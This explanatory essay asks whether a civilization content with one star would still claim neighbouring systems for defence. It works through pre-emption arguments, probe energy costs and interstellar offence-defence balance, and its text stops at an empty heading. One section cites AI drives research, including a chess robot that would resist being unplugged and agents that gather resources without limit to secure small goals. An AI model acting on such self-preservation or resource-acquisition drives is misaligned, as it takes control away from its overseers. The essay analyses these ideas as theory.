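# Would a civilization that wants only one star system still expand for its own defence?

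## What does it mean for a civilization to have enough?

Interstellar expansion is the spread of a civilization beyond the star system where it arose. Writers usually assume the motive is growth in energy, living space or population. But a civilization could have goals that one star and its planets can fully meet. It might still send craft to neighbouring systems for safety, to keep a dangerous rival from reaching them or to see one coming. People have mostly argued over whether it would do so as a side issue in debates about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen a sign of intelligent life elsewhere when it seems likely to arise.

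### Two curves

We can plot how well things are going by a civilization's own standards against its resources R, measured in watts or star systems. If its values are satiable, the line rises to a ceiling and then stays flat. If R* is the amount that suffices, value is R/R* below that point and 1 above it. If its values are unbounded, the line never stops rising. In the simplest version it is straight, so twice the resources are always twice as good.

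In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a future that many people would call enough. Their "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion people alive at any time, happy and free, with war over and nature restored, all within our solar system. Suppose each of those people used a million watts, around a hundred times what an American uses now. The total would come to 10^17 watts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so the whole utopia would run on about one part in four billion of its light. (In a single second the Sun emits enough energy to supply present-day humanity for some 600,000 years.)

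On the straight-line view, the same future is close to worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society filling the entire Milky Way would realise one 20-billionth of what was possible. Someone who held this view consistently would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. They grant that this can seem fanatical.

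Some curves fit neither description. The curve 1 − e^(−R/R*) approaches a ceiling without ever reaching it. At five times R* it is at 99.3% of the ceiling, and each further star still adds a little. A civilization with that curve has a direct reason to expand if expansion takes few enough resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilizations, then one civilization's contribution is so small that its part of the curve is almost straight. A civilization will therefore be content with one star only if it cares mainly about what happens in its own domain. If it also objects to cruelty around other stars, it has a reason to go out and stop it, even if it wants little for itself.

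The only evidence on whether a civilization would stop once it had enough comes from humans, and there is little of it. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He thought humanity might meet its absolute needs within a hundred years, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population, but that relative needs might be insatiable. Population growth would also matter for a civilization with one star. If the hundred billion people of the common-sense utopia grew in number by 1% a year, they would need the Sun's entire output in about 2,200 years.

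The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed that civilizations have no internal limits on the scale of their activities, according to Nielsen's *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017). Nielsen's own stagnant civilizations stop growing because they have used the resources available in their galaxy, not because they are content. Carl Sagan and William Newman came closer to describing a civilization that has enough. They supposed that a species which had made itself practically immortal would strictly control its numbers, avoid the dangers of spaceflight and commit itself to lasting stasis. Nielsen, who quotes them, thinks the scenario is open to criticism. The physicist Claudius Gros, whose argument Paul Gilster summarised in Centauri Dreams' *On Expansion into the Galaxy* (2005), cited falling birth rates in industrial countries as a reason to doubt that the urge to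 fill every niche lasts. A later Centauri Dreams essay suggests that even large physics experiments and near-light-speed travel might not require a significant fraction of one star's output. A few decades of birth rates in one species are very weak evidence about civilizations that last for millions of years. Still, satiable values only need to be possible for the question of defensive expansion to arise, and nothing in the literature rules them out.

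### Wanting stars as a means

Philosophers distinguish an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it wants as steps towards the final ones. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses this distinction to analyse very capable artificial agents, though the reasoning applies to any competent planner. Bostrom imagines an agent that cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet. He argues that it would still have instrumental reasons to gather resources from far outside, because it could use them to compute better plans for the planet and to build stronger defences around it. If gathering resources becomes easy enough, even a small gain in safety justifies gathering more, and the process might go on indefinitely.

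If a civilization that controls resources R gets value V(R) from them and keeps its home safe with probability P(R), its prospects are roughly P(R) × V(R). Satiable values make V flat beyond one star, but P can keep changing as R grows, so the civilization's prospects can too.

Suppose a civilization with one star has a 99% chance of surviving some long period, and taking ten systems would cut that chance to 90%, perhaps because the new settlements turn on it. If V, the value it places on its holdings, rises in proportion to the number of systems, it should still expand, since 0.90 × 10 is far more than 0.99 × 1. If V is flat, so that one system is enough, it should stay put, because expanding would only lower its chance of survival. If taking ten systems instead raised the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, both civilizations should expand, and the contented one would do so purely for defence.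 Nearly every disagreement about defensive expansion is about how P, the chance of survival, changes with the number of systems held.

Bostrom drew his conclusion mainly for an agent with no serious rivals. He wrote that where other powerful agents may exist, strategic considerations complicate the reasons for acquiring resources in ways that nobody yet fully understands. A civilization thinking about defence would be in that situation. Safety from rivals resembles Keynes's relative needs, because how much defence is enough depends on how strong the rivals are. A civilization whose wants at home can be fully satisfied could therefore still want resources for defence with no obvious limit.

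### Distances, delays and probes

A light year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, and stars in this part of the galaxy are typically four or five light years apart. Voyager 1, the most distant craft humans have launched, moves at about 17 kilometres a second and would need about 75,000 years to travel 4.2 light years. People who discuss interstellar expansion assume much faster craft.

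| Distance | Trip at 10% of light speed | Trip at 50% | Trip at 90% | Message and reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years (nearest star) | 42 years | 8.4 years | 4.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50 light years | 500 years | 100 years | 56 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 light years | 10,000 years | 2,000 years | 1,100 years | 2,000 years |
| 100,000 light years (width of the Milky Way's disc) | 1 million years | 200,000 years | 110,000 years | 200,000 years |

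These times are measured by clocks at home and leave out speeding up and braking. The last column matters as much as the others. Nothing travels faster than light, so a government that asks a settlement 50 light years away what it is doing gets the answer a century later. Nielsen observes that over thousands of light years, the civilization that sent the question may have collapsed before the reply arrives.

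The usual vehicle for crossing such gaps in this literature is a self-replicating probe, and nobody expects large fleets. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could copy itself. The probe reaches a star, lands on an asteroid or planet, mines it, and builds copies of itself that leave for further stars. The home civilization has to build only the first few.

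Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, took as their cautious upper limit a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas, whose 500-ton replicator needs 500 years to copy itself. They thought 30 grams might be enough, reasoning from bacteria and from seeds such as the acorn, which weighs a gram and grows into an oak. To stop from half the speed of light with a nuclear fission rocket, a 30-gram payload needs a probe weighing about 35 tonnes at launch, most of it braking fuel. Its kinetic energy would equal roughly nine months of humanity's present energy use, or about a millionth of a second of the Sun's output. A real launcher would waste some energy, but the total would still be tiny for a civilization that commands its star's power. The estimate is weakest on engineering, because Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that future engineers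 will be able to do whatever nature does and to automate any task.

Once launched, the copies could in principle spread fast by astronomical standards. Bjørk (2007), in *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, cites an estimate by the physicist Frank Tipler of between 4 million and 300 million years to search the whole galaxy, depending on speed. A rough calculation in *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox* gives 30 million years at only 0.1% of light speed, though it allows no time for building the copies. But according to *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), probes would face hazards, as living species do, and might become sparser with distance instead of multiplying without limit, as a simple model assumes. Bjørk also reports a concern that the copies might evolve to prey on one another.

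### Three threats

Unknown aliens are the vaguest danger. They may not exist, or they may be microbes that won't build starships for another billion years. If they do exist, they have probably had a head start. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that three quarters of the Milky Way stars that could host complex life are older than the Sun.

An expander already on its way is a more definite danger, and it is hard to rule out because its light takes time to reach us. The economist Robin Hanson calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands fast, visibly alters what it holds and stops others from arising there. Imagine one that set out 9,000 years ago from a point 10,000 light years away, moving at 90% of light speed. Its craft have already covered 8,100 light years, but the light from their departure is still 1,000 light years short of us, so we cannot yet see any sign of them. In 1,000 years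 we would see the expansion begin. It would reach us about 1,100 years after that, and a faster expander would give us less warning.

The third danger is the civilization's own settlers, and it is the only one the civilization can create by trying to protect itself. Gros's model of galactic expansion drops the assumption that colonies automatically inherit all their founders' characteristics. A settlement that takes a century to answer a question could change its loyalties in that time. After enough generations, it may have the founders' technology but different goals, only a few light years from their home.

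### Why a distant danger counts

A civilization that means to last as long as its star would have to consider threats ten million years away, which no human government plans for. The Sun has about five billion years left in its present phase, and even Tipler's slowest estimate for probes to search the galaxy, 300 million years, is 6% of that. Small risks also accumulate. If the chance of a fatal attack is one in a million each year, the chance of surviving a million years is about 37%, and the chance of surviving ten million is about one in 22,000.

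Precautions also take time, so a civilization that waits until it sees a rival may find the neighbouring systems already taken. Bostrom notes that a late starter may have nowhere left to colonise.

All this assumes that the civilization cares about the far future. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, a disaster a thousand years away has about one 23,000th of the weight it would have today, and threats millions of years away count for almost nothing. Bostrom offers a partial reply: discounting shrinks the cost of a probe launched in the far future by the same factor as its benefit, so it gives no reason to stop expanding at some later date. That works when the cost and benefit come close together in time. But a probe launched now to guard against an attack in a million years has its cost today and its benefit a million years later, so only a civilization that barely discounts the future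 would launch it for that reason.

### The main answers

A civilization could expand first and claim as many systems as possible before any rival can, which is where Armstrong and Sandberg's reasoning leads. More modestly, it could hold a limited zone of nearby systems for warning and distance. It could also stay at home, watch the sky, and keep enough force in reserve that attacking it would not be worthwhile. Finally, it could choose not to expand because it sees colonies themselves as the danger. According to John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that no common authority could keep order between the stars, so a colonised space would slide into a war of all against all.

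## Why would a civilization that needs nothing more claim other stars?

A civilization that needs nothing more might still claim other stars because somebody else might claim them first. Armstrong and Sandberg made this argument near the end of *Eternity in six hours*, after calculating that a civilization with the power of one star could send probes to every galaxy within its reach. This ability makes the lack of any sign of aliens more puzzling only if some civilizations would want to use it. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore listed five motives for expansion, which they thought would apply to most alien civilizations and to future humans.

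### Five motives

Two of the motives could lead groups within a civilization to expand even if the rest of it did not want to. Some groups would settle space for its own sake. Armstrong and Sandberg's examples are the British Interplanetary Society, certain religious groups, and total utilitarians, who think a future is better the more total wellbeing it contains. Criminal or oppressed groups would leave to escape, and would need only a few probes to do so. Because the universe is expanding, a group that heads for a distant galaxy at close to the speed of light may be beyond pursuit by the time the authorities work out which way it went.

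A civilization that needs nothing more could still contain groups that want to claim other stars. The word "contented" describes only its majority or its government, and as its total energy supply grows, smaller and smaller minorities have enough energy for a launch.

The majority then has its own reason to expand, which is to stop the breakaway groups. Armstrong and Sandberg think the best way is to get there first, with "police probes" that sit in other systems and prevent unauthorised changes. The probes would have to cover most of the universe, since a runaway group could go anywhere, but they could leave it looking untouched. Gillespie reported in *Silence in the sky* that when Oxford University publicised the paper in 2013, Armstrong said "Pre-emption is perhaps the best reason for expansion". He was referring there to breakaway groups, not aliens.

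A fourth motive is insurance. A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy a civilization that lives around a few stars, and a civilization confined to one galaxy could destroy itself in a war. Settlements far apart would not all die together. But this motive justifies only a few settlements. If each system has a 1% chance of disaster over some long period, and the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all five of a civilization's systems is one in ten billion. Distant settlements also protect the species rather than its home, so a civilization that cares about one particular planet gains little from a copy of itself a thousand light years away.

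The fifth motive matters most for a civilization whose wants can be fully met. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilizations that have their own subgroups under control and are "perfectly willing to see the universe uncolonised", but are unwilling to let another civilization take resources that it might later use as weapons. Each expects the others to think the same way, and knows that one side's reasonable defensive measure looks like an aggressive attack to the other. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that nobody has a good reason to hold back, and that it is better to have unused police systems in place than to be caught by surprise.

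Sandberg gave Gillespie another example, in which slimy aliens want to turn the universe into parking lots or advertising space and other species want to stop them. This is a different motive, because it depends on caring what distant galaxies look like. A civilization that cares only about its home has no reason to object, unless the builders might one day come for its star.

### Capped value, uncapped danger

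As before, the civilization's prospects are V, the value it places on its holdings, multiplied by its chance of survival, and one star has already brought V to its ceiling. Let λ be its yearly risk of ruin, the chance in any one year that something destroys it. The chance that it is still there after T years is e^(−λT), so its prospect of enjoying its good life at that date is

V × e^(−λT).

More stars could help only by lowering λ.

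A civilization with a one-in-a-billion (10^-9) risk of being destroyed each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a billion years. If claiming other systems cut the yearly risk to one in ten billion (10^-10), that chance would rise to about 90%, almost two and a half times as high, even though the civilization consumed no more than before.

Nobody knows the yearly risk, λ, and the gain from expanding can't exceed the danger it removes. If λ were one in ten trillion, a civilization that did nothing would have a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years, and police probes could raise that chance by at most 0.01 percentage points, however many it sent.

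The argument also assumes that the civilization wants to last, but it might want only a limited time, just as it wants only limited resources. Suppose it wants a good million years and doesn't care what happens afterwards. At a yearly risk of 10^-9 it has a 99.90% chance of getting them, and at 10^-10 a 99.99% chance. Even a small objection to expansion would outweigh that difference.

Discounting weakens the argument in a similar way. At a yearly discount rate δ, the total value of the civilization's future is about V/(δ + λ), where V is now the value of one good year. With no discounting, cutting λ from 10^-9 to 10^-10 raises the civilization's expected lifetime from one billion years to ten billion. With a discount rate of 1%, its future is worth about a hundred good years, and the same cut in risk adds only about five minutes to that total. Pre-emption therefore appeals to a civilization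 that has modest yearly wants but cares about its very distant future.

### What it would cost

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the civilization first surrounds its star with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of orbiting collectors that catch most of the star's light. They would build the Sun's swarm from Mercury, which they estimate would take about 31 years to dismantle. They assume that the collectors turn a third of the light into useful power and that the launcher passes on half of that power to the probes. The table gives their figures for sending probes to every galaxy within reach if all the swarm's power went to the launches.

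| Rocket used for braking | Speed (share of light speed) | Probes | Total energy (joules) | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 231 million | 1.1 × 10^29 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10^30 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10^29 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
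| None | 99% | 165 billion | 9.1 × 10^28 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last row is for probes that carry no braking rocket and rely on the expansion of the universe to slow down. The energy column is for the 30-gram replicators. The 500-tonne replicators are about 17 million times heavier, so their launch times are longer in proportion.

A civilization worried about its own neighbourhood would need far fewer probes. A 35-tonne fission probe launched at half the speed of light has 4.87 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, so a thousand have 4.87 × 10^23. Allowing for losses in the collectors and the launcher, launching them all would take less than a hundredth of a second of the Sun's output. If the probes had to carry 500-tonne replicators, they would be much heavier, and launching a thousand would take about a day and a half of the Sun's output.

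Slowing down makes even the heavy version cheap. The mass a rocket needs at launch, as a multiple of the payload it brings to a stop, is

exp(artanh(v/c) / s),

where v/c is the speed it must lose as a fraction of light speed and s is the effective speed of its exhaust on the same scale, about 0.04 for their fission rocket. At half the speed of light the multiple is about a million, which is how 30 grams turns into more than 30 tonnes. At a tenth of the speed of light it is about 12.5. A thousand 500-tonne replicators sent at that lower speed would need only about a twentieth of a second of solar output. They would reach the nearest star in 42 years instead of 8.4, which is a short delay for a civilization planning for a billion years.

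Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest parts of their design are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust along the route. Efficiency matters a great deal because launch mass depends on it exponentially. If the fission rocket released half as much energy per kilogram of fuel, each probe would weigh about 9,600 tonnes at launch instead of 35. Even then, launching the thousand light replicators would take only about two seconds of the Sun's output. The effect of dust is harder to judge for short trips. Dust is much denser between the stars of a galaxy than between galaxies, but a trip of 50 light years is some 80 million times shorter than the longest one they plan at half light speed.

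A civilization could launch the probes without the Dyson swarm. Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia runs on 10^17 watts, and launching a thousand of the 35-tonne probes would take about four months of its total power, or 0.3% of its power over a century. If it did have a swarm, nearly all of the energy would be surplus, because it would have nothing more at home that it valued using the energy for. So a civilization with satiable values gives up less by expanding than one with unbounded values, which could always find another use for the power.

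If self-replicating probes can be built at all, the energy needed to expand would not keep a contented civilization at home. Its reason for staying would have to be the danger that expansion itself creates, or a wish to leave other stars alone.

### Agents that want only a little

The general form of the argument comes from work on artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that nearly any goal-seeking system would develop the same few tendencies, which he called drives, unless its designers counteracted them. These include protecting itself and acquiring resources. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it could not win games while unplugged.

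He later extended this to space in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). Most resources are in space, so a capable system would look for them there. It would want to arrive early, to use them for longer and to prevent others from using them. It would also spread out copies of itself, because damage is usually local. But he based the drive for resources on the premise that better outcomes can "usually" be achieved with more of them, and values that can be fully satisfied are the exception. Only the motives of protecting itself and keeping others out still apply to a civilization that has enough.

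Bostrom's point that an agent concerned only with its home planet might gather resources indefinitely also applies to goals that look even smaller. *Superintelligence 12*, a page from an online reading group on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seemed to have ten, the agent would always find it more valuable to become surer of the count than to stop. A civilization that wants one safe star is in the same position, because it can always become surer that the star is safe. The same page says the incentive would be weaker for agents with short time horizons or goals that take few resources to fulfil.

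The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not the same as wanting something, and that the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection in one kind of primate. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligent beings must be ambitious, but it is weaker against the case for pre-emption, which requires only that a civilization worry about what others might do. Aliens, unlike designed machines, would presumably also be products of natural selection, so they could have evolved a similar urge.

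Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed the claim mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions. An agent spends resources on actions in each region, scores each region's final state, and tries to maximize the total score. It is indifferent to a region if it would give the same score whatever happened there. Other stars are such regions for a civilization that cares only about its home.

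They then prove when such an agent would act in a region it doesn't care about. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it recovers the resources it uses, as a solar panel recovers the energy that went into making it. If a cheap lunch is available and fits with the agent's best plan elsewhere, then at least one best plan includes it. This result is weak, because staying out may be just as good. A stronger theorem shows that if the resources gained also make possible a strictly better outcome in the regions the agent does care about, then every best plan involves acting in the region it is indifferent to.

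A perfectly safe civilization at its ceiling does not meet that condition, since no outcome can score higher. A civilization with some yearly risk of ruin does meet it if we replace the score with its expected value, because resources that reduce the risk make a strictly better outcome possible. That supports gathering material from other systems to build defences at home, but it doesn't directly support pre-emption. In the model, one region can affect another only through the resources the agent holds, so a rival cannot set out from one region to attack another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can handle other agents only by assuming that their agent can already predict what everyone will do.

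An agent that cares a little about a region will still act there if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose by disturbing the region. Suppose a civilization values untouched neighbouring stars at 1% of its maximum utility, and expanding would cut its annual extinction risk, λ, from 10^-9 to 10^-10. Over a billion years, the cut adds about 54 percentage points to its chance of survival, so it would expand. Over a million years, the cut adds only 0.09 points, so it would leave the stars alone.

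This reasoning has a gap, because it assumes that agents maximise. Their wants may be limited, but they would always like to be more certain of getting what they want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an alternative that Herbert Simon proposed in 1956, an agent that accepts any plan that clears a threshold. A civilization like that might decide that a 90% chance of lasting a billion years was good enough. Once it reached 90%, it would have no need to expand, but it would have no need to refrain either, because a huge expansion might also clear the threshold. So it matters whether a civilization is satisfied with its safety as well as with its number of stars, and people who imagine contented civilizations rarely specify which they mean.

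In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what agents would tend to do if their desires were picked at random, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. That bias could favour either expanding or staying home. Claiming the neighbouring systems removes some unknown rivals, but it also creates settlements whose behaviour the home civilization has to guess at.

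### Is the first to grab always the safest?

Armstrong and Sandberg write that "any risk is always minimised by grabbing the universe first", not just that pre-emption often helps. This is the boldest and least secure step in their argument.

The yearly risk λ comes from rivals who might take the neighbouring systems, natural disasters, the civilization's own settlers, and neighbours frightened by its expansion. Claiming the neighbouring systems first reduces the risk from rivals but can increase the risk from settlers and frightened neighbours. Suppose rivals account for 8 × 10^-10 of a total risk of 10^-9, and claiming the systems first lowers the risk from rivals to 10^-10, a reduction of 7 × 10^-10. If the risk from settlers and frightened neighbours rises by more than that, the civilization has made itself less safe. Claiming systems first would always make a civilization safer only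 if this increase were smaller than the reduction in every case.

The case for defensive expansion assumes that expanding provokes nobody. Armstrong and Sandberg recognize that a neighbour may see it as an attack, but they treat this as one more reason to hurry. Their partial answer is stealth. They think a civilization could claim the cosmos discreetly with only slightly more trouble than claiming it openly, because astronomers would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson sphere in a distant galaxy, and the probes are light and give off radiation only briefly as they brake. This is more convincing for distant galaxies than for a system five light years from a neighbour's telescopes.

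Another premise is that the probes stay loyal. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on sending most probes straight to their targets, instead of letting each colony found the next. That leaves at most two steps between the home culture and its furthest descendants, so there are few generations in which goals could change. This works well against errors that build up with each copying, but it is less help in keeping a probe loyal when it must guard the same system for a hundred million years and be intelligent enough to deal with an arriving rival.

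The argument also needs rivals who reason alike, which is an odd premise because Armstrong and Sandberg reject a similar one earlier in the same discussion. They dismiss the idea that all aliens would choose to stay home, since it assumes that all of them share the same motives, but then have every civilization make the same defensive calculation. A civilization could be afraid without assuming that others reason alike, because in a varied universe a single expansionist is enough of a threat. The assumption adds that restraint would be pointless, since everyone else is about to expand. But if all civilizations reason the same way and would prefer an unsettled universe, each could also expect that if it held back, the others would too.

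Game theorists call a choice dominant if it is best whatever the other side does. Claiming other stars first is dominant only if it is also the best choice when no rival would have claimed any. If the neighbouring systems are empty, or their inhabitants are content with what they have, expanding still carries risks but pre-empts nobody, so a civilization may well be safest if it launches nothing.

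What survives is a bet. Let p be the chance that a dangerous rival will take the neighbouring systems if the civilization doesn't. Let g be how much pre-emption improves its chance of survival if such a rival exists, and h how much expansion harms that chance whether or not one does. Then grabbing first is worthwhile if

p × g > h.

If g is 50 percentage points and h is 1, expansion is worthwhile whenever p is above 2%, and a civilization that knew nothing about its neighbours could hardly be confident that p was lower. If h is 20 points, p has to exceed 40%. The case for pre-emption is strong if expansion is nearly harmless and weak otherwise. Armstrong and Sandberg show that expansion could take very little energy, but that does not mean it would be nearly harmless.

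The advice is also useful only to a civilization that can still be first. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the possibility that an early civilization has already filled this part of the universe with probes programmed to prevent anyone else from building their own. They think this could last if whoever arrives first has a strong enough advantage. If their reasoning about pre-emption is right, it would have applied equally to any older civilization with a head start. A young civilization that followed the advice might then unknowingly violate an older one's ban on building probes. Its chances would depend on how hard it is to take a system from its current holder.

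## Is attack or defence easier between stars?

The offence-defence balance is how much effort an attacker needs to overcome each unit of a defender's effort. If storming a system takes a hundred times the effort of holding it, claims are easy to keep, but a civilization that wants only one system has little to fear from a rival next door, so the gain from getting there first, g, is small. If attack is easy, g could be large, but claims are hard to keep, because a rival could destroy a police probe as easily as it could wreck the home system.

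The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea of an offence-defence balance in 1978 to gauge how likely states are to fight. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people have since used the term for other things, including how difficult an attack is and how much damage it does. These can differ for a civilization with one star, because conquest could be very hard while destruction is easy. A rival that wants the system's resources has to take it more or less whole, but one that only wants to remove a possible threat can wreck it.

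### Three weapons

Much of the recent discussion goes back to *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay that the AI researcher Beren Millidge posted in November 2025. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presented its argument in 2026. Wiblin imagines two equal civilizations that have already invented everything useful. Each is powered by all the stars of its own galaxy, and the galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, roughly the distance from here to Andromeda. He concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage.

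A laser beam gives no warning, because nothing can outrun it. Wiblin supposes that collectors around a galaxy's stars all fire at one point and deliver 10^35 watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes a little over 10^32 joules, so the beam could do it in about two thousandths of a second. Wiblin says a few microseconds, but the error doesn't affect the argument. Nobody can steer a beam after firing it, however. An attacker in Andromeda sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway, but a habitat that changes its orbit now and then could be almost anywhere, and a beam wide enough to cover every possibility would be too weak to do much harm.

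With sensors and thrusters, a relativistic projectile can choose a target near the end of its flight and follow it. It needs no explosives, because its kinetic energy is enough. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculated that a tonne moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.33 gigatons of TNT, about half the yield of the world's nuclear stockpile. Any interstellar probe is therefore a weapon if it doesn't brake. At that speed, Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probe would hit with about 116 gigatons, or eighteen times the stockpile.

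Projectiles travel slower than light, so a defender may see them coming. Wiblin estimates up to 250,000 years of warning for one launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed. Space is so empty that a small sideways push, enough to overcome the projectile's own steering, will make it miss its target for good, so the defender doesn't have to destroy it. A laser can supply the push by boiling material off the projectile's surface, and it can also blind the sensors. The defender only has to slightly change the course of a mass that the attacker had to accelerate to nearly the speed of light.

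An invasion fleet has to brake before it arrives, and its exhaust then points towards the defenders, which makes it hard to surprise them. Wiblin says the plume of a fleet from another galaxy would be visible for thousands of years. He estimates that a fleet needs about as much equipment for braking as for speeding up. That estimate is generous to the attacker, because Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket, at half the speed of light, needs a launch mass a million times the mass that arrives. The ships that survive then face a defender whose industry is nearby, while their own is millions of light years away.

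Wiblin's defender would lift the hydrogen out of stars and spread it among billions of mobile habitats on shifting, randomised orbits, instead of clustering around the stars. It would build networks of sensors far beyond the galaxy's edge and scatter dust along likely lines of attack to damage projectiles and make them visible. It would also keep weapons in reserve and hunt down any self-replicating probe that got through.

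### A physicist's objections

A physics review, Space-Warfare-Analysis' *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections to Millidge's essay and still accepts that its conclusion is probably right. The most serious concerns how tightly a laser can focus. Light spreads as it travels, and the radius r of the spot it makes at distance L is

r = 1.22 × λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the laser array. Over 2.5 million light years, an array 1,000 kilometres wide would make a spot about 58 million kilometres across. The reviewer is right that this is useless as a weapon, but exaggerates the size of array needed. According to the review, it would have to be 10^14 to 10^15 metres wide. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 300 kilometres in radius, the formula gives about 10^11 metres, or two thirds of the distance from the Earth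 to the Sun. That is enormous, but not obviously beyond a civilization that has surrounded billions of stars with collectors.

The reviewer also objects that emitters scattered across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, since signals between them would take thousands of years. But the attackers wouldn't need to, because each star's collectors could aim their own array at a planet whose position is predictable and fire on a schedule agreed long before. The reviewer adds that matter between the galaxies would absorb much of the beam. That seems wrong, because Andromeda's starlight makes the same crossing and people can see it with the naked eye.

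The reviewer doubts that a defender could deflect a projectile with little energy, and gives the example of a million-tonne projectile moving at 90% of light speed. If the defender gives it a sideways speed of 25 metres a second when it is one light-hour away, it will miss by 100 kilometres, because it takes about 4,000 seconds to arrive. The review estimates that this push would take about 10^20 joules. Launching the projectile would take about 1.2 × 10^26 joules, roughly a million times as much, so the example supports Millidge. The estimate for the push may also be too high. If the lasers were well to one side of the projectile's path, the pressure of their light could supply the push for about 2 × 10^19 joules, without boiling off any material.

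The 4,000-second figure is correct only if somebody was already tracking the projectile. If the defender first sees it at one light-hour, the light has taken an hour to arrive and impact is 400 seconds away. A laser pulse sent at once would reach the projectile about 210 seconds before impact. The push would have to be nineteen times harder, and about 1,200 times harder if the target were an Earth-sized planet. Even so, deflecting the projectile would take only about a thousandth of the launch energy.

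The reviewer's one remaining serious objection is that Wiblin assumes two equal sides. Aliens that meet will rarely be equally strong, because one will probably have had a head start. Comparing equal sides is a fair way to measure whether attack or defence is easier, but it doesn't show that a weak civilization is safe. A civilization that used its whole galaxy's light would have about 10^37 watts, some 26 billion times the Sun's output. Suppose each joule spent on defence cancelled a million joules of attack. The galactic civilization could still overwhelm a defender using the full output of a single star with about 0.004% of its own power. Holding a thousand neighbouring systems would raise that to about 4%, but only if they could help to defend one another across light years.

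### The case for offence

Some writers think attack has the advantage. Kleitz's *In Defense of Space Offense* (2025) argues that defenders in space lose the concealment, fortified positions and nearby supplies that protect them on Earth, so their best defence is an immediate counterattack. Kleitz is writing about present-day states and their spacecraft, and only part of the argument applies to wars between stars. Defenders would still have little to hide behind, but a civilization defending its home star would have supplies nearby and the attacker would not. Gwern's essay *Colder Wars* goes further, arguing that deterrence fails in space, which makes first strikes almost certain.

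On the other side, a commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, based on intuition rather than calculation.

The strongest argument for offence is that a defender is unlikely to stop every projectile in a large attack. Once both sides can draw on a star's power, this matters more than the defender's advantage in energy. Launching ten thousand of the 35-tonne probes would take less than a tenth of a second of the Sun's output. If the defender stopped each one with 99.9% probability, and the failures were independent, its chance of stopping them all would be about one in 22,000. A single probe would hit with about a two-hundredth of the energy of the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, so a whole civilization would probably survive one hit, but attackers could use heavier projectiles.

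Speed also helps the attacker, because a fast enough projectile arrives just behind its own light. (The physics review says such projectiles arrive "years before" their light, which is impossible.) *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) considers ships so fast that one year passes on board for every 10,000 outside. A signal from such a ship gets ahead of it by only 0.15 seconds for each year of flight, measured from outside. Nobody on a planet in the ship's path would have time to respond.

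Reiss and Feng reach nearly the opposite conclusion. At an acceleration people could bear, a ship like that can move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year, so anyone who learned its route could put something in its way. A drifting 100-kilogram object would hit it with about 10^23 joules, roughly the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. They think this vulnerability would give the crew a strong reason to hide. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) suggests that collisions with ordinary interstellar matter might rule out such speeds. It also describes how a fast ship would scatter the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which might leave a detectable trace, though this would reach the target only slightly before the ship.

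Ships this fast are also unlikely weapons between neighbouring stars. Reiss and Feng's ships would need about 10,000 light years to reach full speed at a comfortable acceleration. To reach that speed within five light years, a projectile would have to accelerate at about 1,900 times Earth's gravity the whole way. That may be possible for a lump of metal, but nobody has suggested how to build the launcher.

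### Five light years instead of 2.5 million

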